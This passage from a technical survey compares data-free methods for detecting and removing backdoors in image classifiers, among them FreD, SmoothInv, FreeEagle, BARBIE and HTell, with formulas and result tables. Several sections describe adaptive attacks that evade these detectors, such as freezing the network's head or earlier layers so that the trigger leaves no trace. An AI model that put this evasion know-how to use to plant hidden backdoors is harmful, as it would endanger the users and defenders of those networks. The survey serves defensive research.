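With $\lambda=0$, nothing explicitly trains the student to ignore patches, yet the attack success rate fell from 100% to 8.9%. Yan and colleagues attribute this to the student's batch-normalisation (BN) layers, which updated their running averages on images with generated patches. BN statistics can evidently affect how strongly a network reacts to its trigger, as well as record traces of it.

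DHBE appears to lose less accuracy than ABD, perhaps because its student has the same architecture as the teacher and starts from the teacher's weights, while ABD's students were smaller and trained from scratch. But DHBE's patch generator suits small local triggers, and Yan and colleagues present the method as a solution for patch backdoors only. DHBE took about six hours per CIFAR-10 network on one GPU.

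Neither defence tests whether the original network had a backdoor. DHBE assumes that someone has already diagnosed one, and Hong and colleagues leave data-free detection to future work. Their shuffling score could help a defender score each class's reconstructions and leave out the suspicious ones before searching for a trigger. If nearly all the suspicious reconstructions belonged to one class, that class would be worth examining further.

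## Why realistic images can still mislead a trigger search

A reconstruction can look like a photograph and contain no trigger, yet small changes to it can affect the network's output quite differently from small changes to a photograph. If one faint pattern changes the network's prediction on every reconstruction, a trigger search may return that pattern instead of the trigger. Such a pattern, called a universal perturbation, can exist whether or not the network has a backdoor. Sun and Kolter note that the usual trigger search looks for the smallest universal perturbation in the form of a patch, so it distinguishes a trigger from an ordinary weakness only by size.

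Repairing the network by fine-tuning it on images it has not fitted also changes its weights more than necessary, which reduces its accuracy on real images.

### Four sets of traffic signs

Chen and colleagues tested whether better-looking images lead to better repairs. They poisoned a classifier of German traffic signs and repaired it with each of four base sets: real images, GMI reconstructions, sharper reconstructions from a StyleGAN generator, and images from their own method, FreD. The StyleGAN images looked almost perfect, but repairs with them varied a lot from run to run and left an average attack success rate more than ten times as high as repairs with real images.

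The size of the trigger that the search found on each base set suggests why:

| Base set | Norm of the trigger found |
|---|---|
| Real images | 41.4 |
| GMI | 32.2 |
| StyleGAN | 35.7 |
| FreD | 39.2 |

A smaller norm means a smaller change was enough to alter the network's predictions. The sharper pictures closed little more than a third of the gap between GMI and real images, while FreD closed about three quarters of it.

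A second measurement supports this. Chen and colleagues computed the strongest universal perturbation for each base set, scaled it to length 1, and gradually amplified it. Real images needed a stronger perturbation than GMI images to reach the same error rate. GMI's objective rewards a realistic picture that the network assigns to the right class, but it does not account for how the network classifies slightly altered versions of that picture.

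The norms come from one poisoned network and have no error margins. The search that produced them was part of a repair and, unlike a detector's search, did not treat each class separately, so the table measures how fragile the images are in general, not how the classes compare.

### Images the network has not fitted

Training stops when small changes to the weights no longer reduce the loss much. For an image $x$ of class $y$ that the network has fitted well, the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights $\theta$ is therefore close to zero. Chen and colleagues use the size of this gradient to measure parameter stability:

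$$\big\lVert\nabla_\theta\,L\big(f_\theta(x),y\big)\big\rVert_1 .$$

The norm is the sum of the absolute values for all the weights. It was at most 0.001 for 90% of clean images, but generally higher and more widely spread for GMI and StyleGAN reconstructions.

The last layer shows what such a low value requires. If $h$ is the hidden representation that enters this layer, and the network gives the correct class probability $f_y$, the layer's weights contribute

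$$2\,(1-f_y)\,\lVert h\rVert_1$$

to the norm. If the absolute values in $h$ add up to 100, this contribution stays below 0.001 only when $f_y$ exceeds 99.9995%. A reconstruction with a probability of 99% looks like a success by the standards of model inversion, but the last layer alone would contribute 2.

A rough calculation shows why this matters for fine-tuning. Let $g$ be the average gradient on the reconstructions and $\eta$ the step size. The network has already converged on real images, so their own gradient is close to zero, and one fine-tuning step changes their loss by approximately

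$$\tfrac12\,\eta^2\,g^{\top}Hg,$$

where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss on real images. Near a minimum this is a cost, and it grows with the square of the gradient. Doubling the gradient on the reconstructions would make the damage from that step four times as large.

The comparison may be slightly unfair to reconstructions, because Chen and colleagues took their clean base sets from the network's own training data. New photographs of traffic signs might also have larger gradients than those training images.

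Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) provide separate evidence in *Revisiting the Auxiliary Data in Backdoor Purification* that realism is not enough. They tested seven repair methods against seven attacks, using sets of images for the repair that were 5% as large as the original training set. Images that the network had seen in training preserved its accuracy best. Accuracy fell noticeably with synthetic images, photographs from another collection, and real photographs whose brightness had changed in a way the training data did not include. Methods that change few weights lost less accuracy than ordinary fine-tuning.

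Unfamiliar images sometimes removed a backdoor better than familiar ones. They made ordinary fine-tuning more effective against blended triggers, probably because they pushed the weights further from their poisoned values. Against attacks where familiar images already worked well, unfamiliar images made the results less predictable. Wei and colleagues propose a learned transformation that adjusts the available images so that the suspect network responds to them more as it does to its training data.

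### How FreD stabilises its images

FreD searches over a generator's codes $z$, as GMI does, and adds a loss for each kind of instability. The model-perturbation loss is the gradient norm described above, applied to the generated picture $G(z)$:

$$L_{\mathrm{mp}}(z)=\big\lVert\nabla_\theta\,L\big(f_\theta(G(z)),y\big)\big\rVert_1 .$$

The data-perturbation loss compares the network's output scores before and after adding a perturbation $\delta$ to the picture:

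$$L_{\mathrm{dp}}(z,\delta)=-\cos\big(f_\theta(G(z)),\,f_\theta(G(z)+\delta)\big).$$

The cosine is 1 when the two lists of scores are proportional to each other, so the loss is lowest when the perturbation has no effect. The total is

$$L_{\mathrm{total}}=L_{\mathrm{prior}}+\lambda_{\mathrm{cl}}L_{\mathrm{cl}}+\lambda_{\mathrm{mp}}L_{\mathrm{mp}}+\lambda_{\mathrm{dp}}L_{\mathrm{dp}},$$

where $L_{\mathrm{prior}}$ and $L_{\mathrm{cl}}$ are GMI's realism and class losses. For traffic signs, the three weights are 1,000, 10 and 10. Chen and colleagues choose $\lambda_{\mathrm{mp}}$ by trying several values and keeping the one that gives the smallest sum of the four losses, which a defender could do without clean images.

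In an early experiment, $\delta$ was random noise. Increasing the weight of the data-perturbation loss from 10 to 1,000 reduced the attack success rate after repair from 27% to 2%, but accuracy stayed between 72% and 82%. With the model-perturbation loss instead, accuracy was between 94% and 97%, but the attack success rate stayed between 37% and 49%.

Random noise is a weak test, because an image can withstand it and still give way to a carefully chosen pattern. FreD therefore looks for the most damaging $\delta$ for a whole batch, while the codes adapt to resist it. Solving this exactly would mean generating a new batch for every candidate $\delta$, so the method alternates between them:

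1. Take a trial step with the codes that lowers $L_{\mathrm{dp}}$ for the current $\delta$.
2. Change $\delta$ to raise $L_{\mathrm{dp}}$ on the pictures from the trial codes.
3. Go back to the codes from before the trial step, and update them to lower $L_{\mathrm{total}}$ for the new $\delta$.

The trial step makes $\delta$ target the pictures as they will be after they adapt. FreD repeats the cycle 4,500 times for each class, with 40 pictures in a batch. The published algorithm starts with $\delta=0$, where the cosine is at its maximum and its gradient is zero, so $\delta$ would never change. A working version needs to start $\delta$ at a small nonzero value.

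The next table gives accuracy, followed by attack success rate, when Chen and colleagues added the losses to GMI separately and together.

| Losses | Traffic signs, square trigger | Faces, watermark trigger |
|---|---|---|
| GMI alone | 86.5%, 10.1% | 70.5%, 26.1% |
| With model-perturbation loss | 92.7%, 8.6% | 72.3%, 3.3% |
| With data-perturbation loss | 89.3%, 8.3% | 70.6%, 1.6% |
| With both | 94.5%, 5.9% | 83.5%, 2.9% |

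The model-perturbation and data-perturbation losses have less distinct roles than Chen and colleagues conclude. In their account, the first mainly protects accuracy and the second mainly weakens the backdoor. On traffic signs, however, the two losses reduced the attack success rate almost equally. On faces, neither loss alone did much for accuracy, but together they raised it by 13 percentage points.

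### Repairs with FreD images

Chen and colleagues then repaired traffic-sign networks with eight kinds of backdoor. They used 20 images per class and averaged the results over three runs. The L0-invisible trigger changes few pixels, the L2-invisible trigger keeps the total change small, and the smooth trigger avoids noticeable fine texture. Each cell gives accuracy, then attack success rate.

| Trigger | Real images | Plain inversion | GMI | FreD |
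|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0-invisible | 98%, 3% | 88%, 8% | 93%, 9% | 95%, 2% |
| L2-invisible | 98%, 6% | 95%, 6% | 94%, 48% | 94%, 1% |
| Smooth | 98%, 10% | 82%, 5% | 96%, 3% | 97%, 2% |
| WaNet | 94%, 5% | 17%, 97% | 81%, 16% | 94%, 5% |
| Input-specific | 97%, 2% | 45%, 11% | 89%, 11% | 91%, 10% |
| Square | 96%, 1% | 45%, 16% | 86%, 10% | 94%, 6% |
| Watermark | 96%, 1% | 62%, 9% | 84%, 30% | 87%, 9% |
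| Blend | 96%, 8% | 68%, 55% | 82%, 48% | 92%, 22% |

The improvement is largest for WaNet, where plain inversion ruined the classifier and left the warped backdoor almost intact, while FreD matched real images on both measures. Realistic images misled the repair most clearly on the L2-invisible trigger, where GMI left an attack success rate of 48% and the noise-like images from plain inversion left 6%.

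FreD did not always repair networks as well as real images did. The blended trigger worked 22% of the time after repair with FreD and 8% after repair with real images. On the PubFig face classifier, it worked 52% of the time after repair with FreD, though real images had not removed it either. On CIFAR-10, a network with the L0-invisible trigger had 76% accuracy after repair with FreD and 89% with real images.

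Chen and colleagues also compared FreD with CLP, which removes channels that could strongly amplify small input changes. CLP works from the weights alone and needs no images. It did about as well as FreD on both invisible triggers and the input-specific one, but against WaNet it reduced accuracy to 1% and left the attack success rate at 99%.

If the defender has a few real images, FreD can use them through an optional loss that pulls the hidden representation of each generated picture towards those of real images in its class. Repairing the PubFig classifier with one real image per class gave 44% accuracy and a 35% attack success rate. Adding 20 FreD images per class raised accuracy to 86% and cut the attack success rate to 0%, slightly better than the result with 20 real images per class.

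These results concern removal, so they don't measure false alarms. FreD also relies on a pretrained generator, and Chen and colleagues did not compare it with BN-guided reconstructions. FreD is GMI with extra losses, so comparing the two gives good evidence that stability matters, but it doesn't indicate how stable DeepInversion's images are.

### Stability of BN-guided images

The nearest evidence on BN-guided images comes from research on quantisation. In *Robustness-Guided Image Synthesis for Data-Free Quantization*, Bai, Yang and colleagues (2023) examined GDFQ, which trains a generator with a class loss and a BN penalty. In their plots, the classifier's loss changed gradually around one real image and sharply around one synthetic image. They also report that GDFQ's images were about as sensitive to perturbations as pure noise, even though the classifier recognised them.

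Their remedy penalises changes in the network's features and predictions when an image is shifted, resized or made noisier, or when the weights change slightly. The penalty applies only above a threshold, which they set without real data by measuring the same changes on 1,000 noise images. Together with more varied class labels, the penalty raised the ImageNet accuracy of a ResNet-50 stored with 4-bit numbers from 52.1% to 62.2%.

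BN matching therefore does not seem to guarantee stability. But the perturbations were mostly random or ordinary image changes, while a trigger search looks for the most damaging pattern. DeepInversion also optimises pixels directly rather than through a generator, and Bai and colleagues leave such methods to future work.

*Sharpness-Aware Data Generation for Zero-shot Quantization* (2025) takes the quantised network's sharpness into account when generating images. Sharpness is how quickly the network's loss rises when its weights change slightly.

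A defender could add FreD's two losses to DeepInversion's objective, because neither loss depends on a generator. The model-perturbation loss would slow each step, since the optimiser has to differentiate a gradient. Without a generator to restrict the search, the images might also become stable in some way that photographs are not. This combination does not appear to have been tested.

### A target class that no longer stands out

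Fragile images can make a detector miss a backdoor. Suppose a search on reconstructions from a ten-class network returns these trigger sizes, with the true target last:

$$14,\ 18,\ 11,\ 20,\ 16,\ 13,\ 17,\ 15,\ 19,\ 12.$$

The median is 15.5 and the median distance from it is 2.5, or about 3.7 after the usual scaling. The target's score in the outlier test is

$$\frac{|12-15.5|}{3.7}\approx0.9,$$

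well below the cutoff of 2. Another class has an even smaller trigger, so simply picking the smallest would also give the wrong answer. With the other nine sizes unchanged, the target would need a trigger smaller than about 8 to cross the cutoff.

In the earlier ten-class example, a trigger of the same size scored about 10, because the other classes needed changes of about 50. The backdoor is equally strong in both examples, but in the second, universal perturbations have made the other classes almost as easy to reach as the backdoor's target class.

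Chen and colleagues measured much milder fragility. The norm on GMI images was 22% below the norm on real images. If the nine ordinary sizes in the earlier example shrank by 22% and the target stayed at 12, the target's score would fall only from about 10 to about 9. If the target shrank by the same proportion too, its score would not change. The search would miss the backdoor only if the images were much more fragile, the trigger were closer in size to ordinary changes between classes, or fragility varied a lot between classes.

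Making the images more stable could also make a backdoor harder to detect. In a poisoned network, the most damaging universal perturbation may be the trigger itself. FreD's data-perturbation loss would then favour images on which the trigger has little effect, and moving them to the target class would take a larger change than it does for real images. The formula sets no limit on the size of $\delta$, although small steps slow its growth.

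Chen and colleagues report somewhat reassuring results from repairing CIFAR-10 networks with the Neural Cleanse method. With plain reconstructions, the attack success rate stayed above 89% for four of six triggers. With FreD images it was between 0% and 45.5%, and never more than about two percentage points above the result with real images. The search on FreD images must therefore have found patterns close enough to the triggers to be useful for repair. Chen and colleagues do not report the sizes of the patterns for each class, which a detector would need.

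The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) describes tests on representative samples as essential to trigger searches. These searches gave acceptable results in more than half of the TrojAI rounds but had difficulty when several triggers shared a target class or when a trigger resembled ordinary image content.

### Smoothing the classifier instead

SmoothInv, the single-image method of Sun and Kolter, leaves the image alone and makes the classifier less sensitive. It replaces the suspect network $f$ with the average of its predictions on $N$ noisy copies of the input:

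$$G(x)=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}f(x+\epsilon_i),\qquad \epsilon_i\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2I).$$

It then searches for a perturbation $p$ that makes the averaged network predict class $t$:

$$\min_{\lVert p\rVert_2\le r}\ -\log G_t(x+p).$$

The limit $r$ is 5 or 10, with pixel values between 0 and 1. The search takes 400 steps and uses 40 noisy copies, although 10 were usually enough.

Averaging over noisy copies of an image weakens patterns that work only with exact pixel values. Suppose a perturbation reaches the target class only within a band 0.02 wide along one direction in pixel space. With noise of standard deviation 0.25, only about 3% of the copies fall inside the band, so the perturbation hardly changes the average. The gradient points instead towards a trigger that still works on most of the copies.

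Sun and Kolter compared the attack success rates of triggers that different methods recovered from one real image, given the target class. The rates are averages over ten starting images.

| Network and trigger | Original trigger | Neural Cleanse | Same search, no smoothing | SmoothInv |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TrojAI, polygon | 100% | 12.2% | 36.0% | 88.0% |
| Two ImageNet classes, 30-by-30 square | 54.0% | 16.0% | 54.0% | 88.2% |
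| ImageNet, nine pixels | 99.3% | 0% | 84.1% | 99.5% |
| ImageNet, one pixel | 79.7% | 0% | 84.9% | 99.5% |

Smoothing improved the search on all four networks. The recovered patterns often resembled the original triggers and appeared in the right part of the image, but were not exact copies. The one-pixel trigger changes an image by an average distance of 1.04, while the limit for SmoothInv was at least 5. This may explain why the trigger SmoothInv recovered worked more often than the original.

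An optional version removes the noise with a diffusion model before classification. It did worse on all four networks because the denoising also weakened the trigger. It failed completely on a trigger made of random noise, while the version without denoising still recovered patterns that worked 65% of the time, or 91% with a larger limit.

The limit on $p$ is the same for every class, so SmoothInv cannot compare trigger sizes. Instead, it adds the perturbation for each class to other images. In the four poisoned networks, only the perturbation for the true target changed the predictions for most of these images. This test requires more than one image. Sun and Kolter chose among the eight combinations of noise level and size limit by attack success rate, which also requires more than one image.

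The starting image may not have to be real. On the network with the nine-pixel trigger, searches from all-white and all-black images both gave patterns with a 100% success rate. Searches from two photographs whose backgrounds were busy where the trigger belonged gave patterns with success rates of 82% and 75%. A plain background apparently made the trigger easier to recover, but these results come from only one network, whose trigger was a small patch in a fixed position.

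Sun and Kolter left detection to later work, and Mirzaei and colleagues have since tested SmoothInv as a detector. On CIFAR-10, it classified 86.3% of networks correctly for BadNets, ten percentage points better than Neural Cleanse, and 68.9% for WaNet, five points better. The smaller gain on WaNet is unsurprising, since Sun and Kolter designed the method for patches. On TrojAI, its accuracy fell from 78.2% in the first round to 59.3% in the hardest round.

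A defender without data could start SmoothInv from a blank image or a reconstruction, then test the recovered pattern on other reconstructions. But if the network's predictions on those reconstructions were fragile, patterns recovered for ordinary classes would change them too, and a clean network could appear to have a backdoor. Running the test on the smoothed network might help, if it still recognises the reconstructions under the added noise.

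## Detection from hidden representations, without images

A detector may not need images, because any trigger, whatever it looks like, has to change the signals that reach the network's later layers. A defender who has the weights can feed signals into those layers directly.

Split the network into earlier layers $e$ and later layers $g$, so that $f(x)=g(e(x))$. The vector $h=e(x)$ is the hidden representation of the image. In the simplest case $g$ is only the final layer, which gives class $i$ the score $w_i\cdot h+b_i$. If the trigger changes $h$ to $h+\delta$, the target class $t$ beats another class $j$ when

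$$(w_t-w_j)\cdot h+(w_t-w_j)\cdot\delta+(b_t-b_j)>0 .$$

On an image of class $j$ the first term is negative, so the other two have to outweigh it. A white square and a warp change the pixels in very different ways, but both have to satisfy this inequality. If the backdoor has given the target class unusual weights or an unusual bias, the defender can look for those without finding the pixels that produce $\delta$. But the attacker could avoid this by leaving the final layer normal and making the earlier layers produce a suitable $\delta$.

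Searching near the end of a network also involves fewer numbers. The final layer of a ResNet-18 receives 512, compared with 3,072 pixel values in a traffic-sign image. A middle layer can receive more numbers than the image has. In a standard VGG-16 for images of that size, the eighth layer receives 4,096 (256 channels of 4 by 4 positions). Searching at a middle layer still avoids the earlier layers, where triggers differ most.

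### DF-TND: exciting hidden neurons from noise

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Practical Detection of Trojan Neural Networks*, went part of the way. Their data-free detector, DF-TND, still changes an image, but it aims at hidden activations instead of a class. It starts from any image $x$, which can be random noise, and stamps it with a mask $m$ and a pattern $p$ as Neural Cleanse does. It then solves

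$$\max_{m,\,p,\,w}\ \sum_i w_i\,r_i(\hat x)-\lambda\lVert m\rVert_1,\qquad w_i\ge0,\quad \sum_i w_i=1,$$

where $\hat x$ is the stamped image and $r_i$ is the $i$th activation just before the network's final classification layers. The weights $w_i$ let the search choose which activations to raise. For a fixed image, the best choice puts all the weight on the strongest one. Earlier work had found that poisoned networks have unusually high values in a few activations, so exciting the neurons should tend to recreate the trigger.

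No class appears in this objective. DF-TND brings in the classes afterwards, by measuring how much each class score $z_k$ has risen on average over $N$ starting images:

$$L_k=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[z_k(\hat x_i)-z_k(x_i)\big].$$

If $L_k$ exceeds a chosen threshold, the detector reports a backdoor with target class $k$.

Starting from noise images, DF-TND separated ten poisoned networks from ten clean ones with an AUC of 0.99. The patterns it recovered from poisoned networks often had the trigger's shape, though their colour and position could differ. Patterns from clean networks looked like noise. Weaker backdoors were harder to detect. At a poison rate of 0.5%, the trigger worked only 30% of the time and the AUC fell to 0.70.

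The method did much worse when Fu and colleagues tested it. They set its threshold so that it flagged about 5% of clean networks. On VGG-16 networks trained on CIFAR-10, it then detected between 0% and 3% of poisoned networks, depending on the attack. On ResNet-50 networks trained on 20 ImageNet classes, it detected 76% of ordinary patch backdoors. They suspect that the method needs a deep network to recover good images. This would fit the original results, whose published examples of recovered triggers come from ResNet-50 networks.

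### FreeEagle: one representation per class

FreeEagle, the detector that Fu and colleagues built, leaves out the image altogether. For small networks it makes the split near the middle, and for those with more than 30 layers at about the tenth layer. It then finds a representation that the later layers assign confidently to each class $k$:

$$h_k=\arg\min_h\ \big[-\log g_k(h)+\lambda\lVert h\rVert_2\big].$$

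This is plain model inversion started partway through the network. The penalty, with $\lambda=0.005$, keeps the numbers small. If the preceding layer can only output non-negative values, the search resets any negative number to zero. FreeEagle runs the search twice for each class and averages the two results.

Next, it passes each representation through the later layers and records the probabilities of the *other* classes. These form a table with one row for each class $k$ and one column for each class $c$. With $n$ classes, the average of a column is

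$$v_c=\frac1n\sum_{k\ne c}g_c(h_k).$$

Training a backdoor into a model makes its later layers let the trigger's features override those of other classes. Fu and colleagues argue that this leaves the model slightly biased towards the target class even when no trigger is present. The probabilities can be tiny, for instance 0.01 for the target class and 0.00001 for another wrong class. Photographs vary too much in quality to show such differences reliably, but an optimised representation is more stable.

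The test for an outlying column uses the first and third quartiles, $Q_1$ and $Q_3$, of the column averages:

$$S=\frac{\max_c v_c-Q_3}{Q_3-Q_1}.$$

Suppose the ten column averages, in units of 0.0001, are 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 4, 4, 5 and 6. The quartiles are 2 and 4, so $S=(6-4)/2=1$. If a backdoor raises the largest average to 20, $S$ becomes 8.

Naturally similar classes complicate this. In a clean CIFAR-10 network, the representation of a dog gives a fairly high probability to "cat", so the cat column already stands out. A weak backdoor may raise another column to a similar level, which makes the largest column less unusual. In one example, $S$ was 0.96 for a clean network and 0.40 for a poisoned one. FreeEagle therefore flags networks whose $S$ is far above or below the usual clean value, which it takes to be 1.0 for colour images and 1.5 for grey ones.

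Each row starts from a different class, so the table also covers source-specific backdoors without a separate search for every pair of classes. The next table gives detection rates, then false-positive rates.

| Networks | Patch, all classes | Blended, all classes | Patch, source-specific | Blended, source-specific |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs, GoogLeNet | 0.99, 0.03 | 0.99, 0.04 | 0.89, 0.03 | 0.76, 0.04 |
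| 20 ImageNet classes, ResNet-50 | 0.99, 0.04 | 0.86, 0.03 | 0.74, 0.03 | 0.73, 0.04 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | 0.98, 0.03 | 0.73, 0.04 | 0.71, 0.05 | 0.72, 0.05 |
| MNIST, small network | 0.97, 0.03 | 0.81, 0.05 | 0.78, 0.03 | 0.70, 0.04 |

Neural Cleanse detected at most 23% of the networks poisoned with source-specific patches, even with clean images. FreeEagle also detected 62% of networks with a naturally occurring trigger, such as a meadow behind a sheep. FreeEagle works best with many classes, because an outlier is easier to recognise among 43 columns than among ten.

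These rates somewhat overstate what a defender could achieve without knowing which attack to prepare for. Fu and colleagues set a separate threshold for each combination of dataset, network and attack, using 30% of the clean and poisoned networks, and tested on the rest. When they pooled all the networks and attacks, the detection rate fell to 65%, with a false-positive rate of 4%, which was still well above the detection rates of Neural Cleanse (28%) and DF-TND (11%).

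The FreeEagle paper also tests an attack designed to evade its detector. The attacker trains the earlier layers to give triggered images nearly the same representation as real images of the target class, then freezes those layers and trains the rest on clean data, so the later layers learn nothing about the trigger. When attacker and defender split the traffic-sign network at the tenth layer, the detection rate dropped to 44%, but confining the backdoor to so few layers also reduced the attack success rate to about 5%. When the attacker used the first 16 layers instead, FreeEagle still detected 79% of the networks by inspecting from the tenth layer.

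### BARBIE: a contest between representations

Some attackers train the network so that triggered and clean images have similar hidden representations, which defeats detectors that measure the distance between them. BARBIE, by Zhang and colleagues, measures influence instead. It mixes the representations of two classes and records how much of one it takes to change the prediction. For representations $v_b$ and $v_k$ of classes $b$ and $k$, the relative competition score is

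$$\mathrm{RCS}_{b\to k}=\min\big\{\beta:\ g\big((1-\beta)v_b+\beta v_k\big)\text{ predicts }k\big\}.$$

Suppose the later layers are linear and no third class is involved. If class $b$ leads class $k$ by 6 points at $v_b$, and class $k$ leads by 2 points at $v_k$, the prediction switches from $b$ to $k$ at $\beta=6/(6+2)=0.75$. A score this high means that $v_b$ dominates the mixture. If the leads were 2 and 6 instead, the score would be 0.25.

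Zhang and colleagues first computed the scores from real CIFAR-10 images, using triggered images to represent the target class. In a clean network, the two classes they highlighted averaged 0.52 and 0.44. With an ordinary patch backdoor, the target's average rose to 0.65, because the trigger's features overpower those of every other class. With an input-specific backdoor, it fell to 0.17, because a trigger made for one image has little effect on others. A source-specific backdoor lowered the source class's average to 0.32. The detector therefore has to look for both unusually high and unusually low averages.

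Without images, BARBIE has to find the representations by optimisation, and it makes two sets. The ordinary set minimises the class loss $\ell(k,g(v))$, much as FreeEagle does. In a poisoned network, though, the result for the target class may mix the features of genuine members with those of the trigger. The isolated set therefore also pushes the other $n-1$ classes away:

$$v_k^{\mathrm{iso}}=\arg\min_v\ \Big[\ell\big(k,g(v)\big)-\frac{\alpha}{n-1}\sum_{j\ne k}\ell\big(j,g(v)\big)\Big].$$

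With $\alpha=0.5$, this should bring out features found only in the target class, including the trigger's. BARBIE then mixes the isolated representation of $b$ with the ordinary one of $k$. When BARBIE used only ordinary representations, its average detection rate fell to 41% on CIFAR-10 and 64% on MNIST but stayed at 99% on traffic signs.

For 43 classes there are 1,806 scores. BARBIE uses each score as an indicator, along with the average for each class, the differences between those averages, and statistics of all the scores, such as their spread and skewness. It records the range of every indicator over a set of clean networks, widens the ranges, and looks for values outside them. It widens them because, with so many indicators, a clean network can easily have one slightly out of range. Without the widening, 16% to 22% of clean networks caused false alarms.

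The evaluation covered more than 10,000 networks and 14 types of attack. In the main tests, on four datasets with up to 43 classes, detection rates were at least 91% for backdoors that affect every class, 84% for source-specific ones and 99% for input-specific ones. False-positive rates ranged from 0.3% to 3.7%. BARBIE also detected at least 99.6% of networks with two published attacks designed to hide differences between representations, while FreeEagle detected as few as 24% of them. With 100 or 200 classes, detection rates were around 90% or higher, and false-positive rates were slightly above 5%.

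Zhang and colleagues then designed two attacks against BARBIE. One penalises any difference between the representations of triggered images and those of real target-class images, and the other spreads the triggered representations out so that inversion is less likely to find them. BARBIE detected nearly every network in both tests. The first result is a little surprising, because if the representations matched perfectly, the later layers would need no special response to the trigger. The match may have been imperfect, or the indicators may also react to other effects of the unusual training.

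### How BARBIE did on other networks

Yu and colleagues later tested BARBIE on 1,350 poisoned and 232 clean networks with many different architectures. It detected 88% of the poisoned networks but also flagged 59% of the clean ones. They suggest that BARBIE's ranges do not account for how much clean networks vary when trained from different random starting weights.

The number of clean reference networks may be part of the explanation. Zhang and colleagues set the ranges for each dataset using about 60 clean networks with the same architecture as the suspects. Yu and colleagues had 150 clean networks for calibration, but these covered 20 combinations of dataset and architecture, an average of seven or eight each. A range measured on eight networks will usually be narrower than one measured on 60, and Zhang and colleagues had found that false alarms increase sharply with fewer clean networks.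 The 59% is therefore probably too pessimistic for a defender with many reference networks, but it may be realistic for one with only a few.

Other comparisons between these papers need similar caution. On traffic-sign networks with ordinary patch triggers, Neural Cleanse detected 100% of the backdoors in Fu and colleagues' experiments and 0% in Zhang and colleagues', although both used GoogLeNet networks. Each paper's new method did best overall in its own tests, and older methods' scores seem to depend heavily on who ran them.

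### HTell: random numbers in the final layers

Yu and colleagues' own detector, HTell, does not optimise anything. It feeds random vectors, or probes, into the network's head, meaning its last block of layers, and averages the probability of each class over $N$ probes:

$$r_i=\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^{N}g_i(h_n).$$

If the largest average exceeds a threshold, HTell flags the network as backdoored and the class with that average as the target. The idea is that a backdoor enlarges the region of representations that the head assigns to the target class, so random vectors fall in that region more often.

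The probes need roughly the same range as real representations. HTell first passes 32 images of random noise through the network to see whether the activations can be negative. If they can't, it normally draws each number in a probe uniformly between 0 and 1. If they can, it uses a Gaussian distribution centred on zero. Using the wrong distribution reduced the detection rate on EfficientNet from 97% to 63%.

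The case of a single linear layer helps explain why random numbers are enough. A uniform probe has an average of 0.5 in every position, so the average score of class $i$ is

$$\tfrac12\sum_j w_{ij}+b_i .$$

If a backdoor raises each of the target's 512 weights by 0.01, the target's average score rises by 2.56. In the softmax, that multiplies the odds of the target against any other class by about 13. With Gaussian probes, the average score for class $i$ is its bias $b_i$, whatever its weights. But scores vary more for a class with larger weights, so on some probes that class has the highest score by a wide margin.

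In the main test, with 4,850 poisoned and 426 clean networks, HTell had a detection rate of 99.03% and a false-positive rate of 2.11%, and took an average of 12.69 milliseconds per network. On the smaller set used to compare methods, FreeEagle detected 35% of the poisoned networks with a false-positive rate of 12.5% and took about nine minutes. The attacks in the main test included input-specific and warped triggers, but most sent every class to a single target, so the test provides little evidence about source-specific backdoors. In a separate test, HTell detected all 64 networks whose backdoors an attacker had added by editing weights directly, with no false alarms among 64 clean networks.

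An all-to-all backdoor may not make any single class stand out, so to detect one, Yu and colleagues compare a network's whole list of averages with the typical list from clean networks. This variant detected 693 of 700 poisoned networks and wrongly flagged 8 of 210 clean ones, but it does not identify the target classes.

An attacker who knows about HTell can evade it quite easily by training a clean network, freezing its head, and then training only the earlier layers on poisoned data. This reduced the detection rate to 10.7% on CIFAR-10 and 5.0% on traffic signs. Ordinary accuracy fell by less than one percentage point, and the trigger worked as well as before. Moving the probes back to the last block before the head restored detection to about 90%, but Yu and colleagues do not report how many clean networks this would flag. The attacker could respond by freezing that block too. Judging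 by the FreeEagle experiments, the backdoor should eventually stop working as the attacker freezes more of the network, but freezing one extra block may not be enough to disable it.

### Reading the weights alone

If a linear head's response to random probes depends mainly on simple sums of its weights, the defender can inspect the weights directly instead. DFBScanner, a companion method from *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection* (Yu, Fang and colleagues, 2026), does this. It uses 62 indicators for the final layer, including each class's bias, the mean and size of its weights, and how much those weights differ from those of other classes.

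They use so many because a backdoor changes different networks in different ways. In some, the target's weights grow. In a ResNet-18 with a blended trigger, the average weight looked ordinary, but the bias had grown. DQ, an earlier detector that uses only the average weight, detected 64% of the poisoned networks in their comparison.

DFBScanner averages the chosen indicators into one score per class and uses cosine similarity to compare these scores with the average scores for clean networks. If the similarity is too low, it flags the network and names the highest-scoring class as the target. With indicators chosen separately for each architecture and dataset, it detected 97.17% of 1,200 poisoned networks, with a false-positive rate of 0.95%. On a larger set, the detection rate was about the same, but the false-positive rate was 4.19%. DFBScanner takes about a millisecond on an ordinary processor.

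It was weaker on CIFAR-10 networks with several fully connected layers at the end, detecting 80% of backdoors in VGG-16 and 66% in CNN6, a much smaller network. Yu and colleagues think the traces of the backdoor are spread over those layers, so the last one contains fewer of them. Freezing the final layer also defeats DFBScanner, with detection rates of 11.7% on CIFAR-10 and 2.5% on traffic signs.

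The DFBScanner and HTell papers both report a false-positive rate of 59% for BARBIE, but these results should count as one experiment. The two papers' figures for BARBIE are identical for every dataset, even though their sets of test networks differ in size.

### Access and cost compared with image reconstruction

Methods that inspect hidden representations need more access to the network than some methods that search for a trigger on reconstructed images. B3D makes its synthetic images through queries, so it can inspect a network behind an online service. The representation methods cannot, because the defender has to put vectors into the middle of the network or read its weights. When the defender has the full model file, one practical advantage of these methods over BN-guided reconstruction is that they do not need BN statistics, so they also suit transformers and networks with folded batch-normalisation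 layers.

The methods differ greatly in running time. Yu and colleagues measured the times below on networks with 200 classes, except those for Neural Cleanse and DF-TND, which they estimated.

| Method | What it optimises | Time per network | What the analyst gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse, real images | Pixels | Over 24 hours | Target class and trigger |
| DF-TND | Pixels | 11.3 hours | Target class and a pattern |
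| BARBIE | Hidden representations | 5.3 hours | Verdict only |
| FreeEagle | Hidden representations | 30 minutes | Target class |
| HTell | Nothing | 15 milliseconds | Target class |
| DFBScanner | Nothing | 1 millisecond | Target class |

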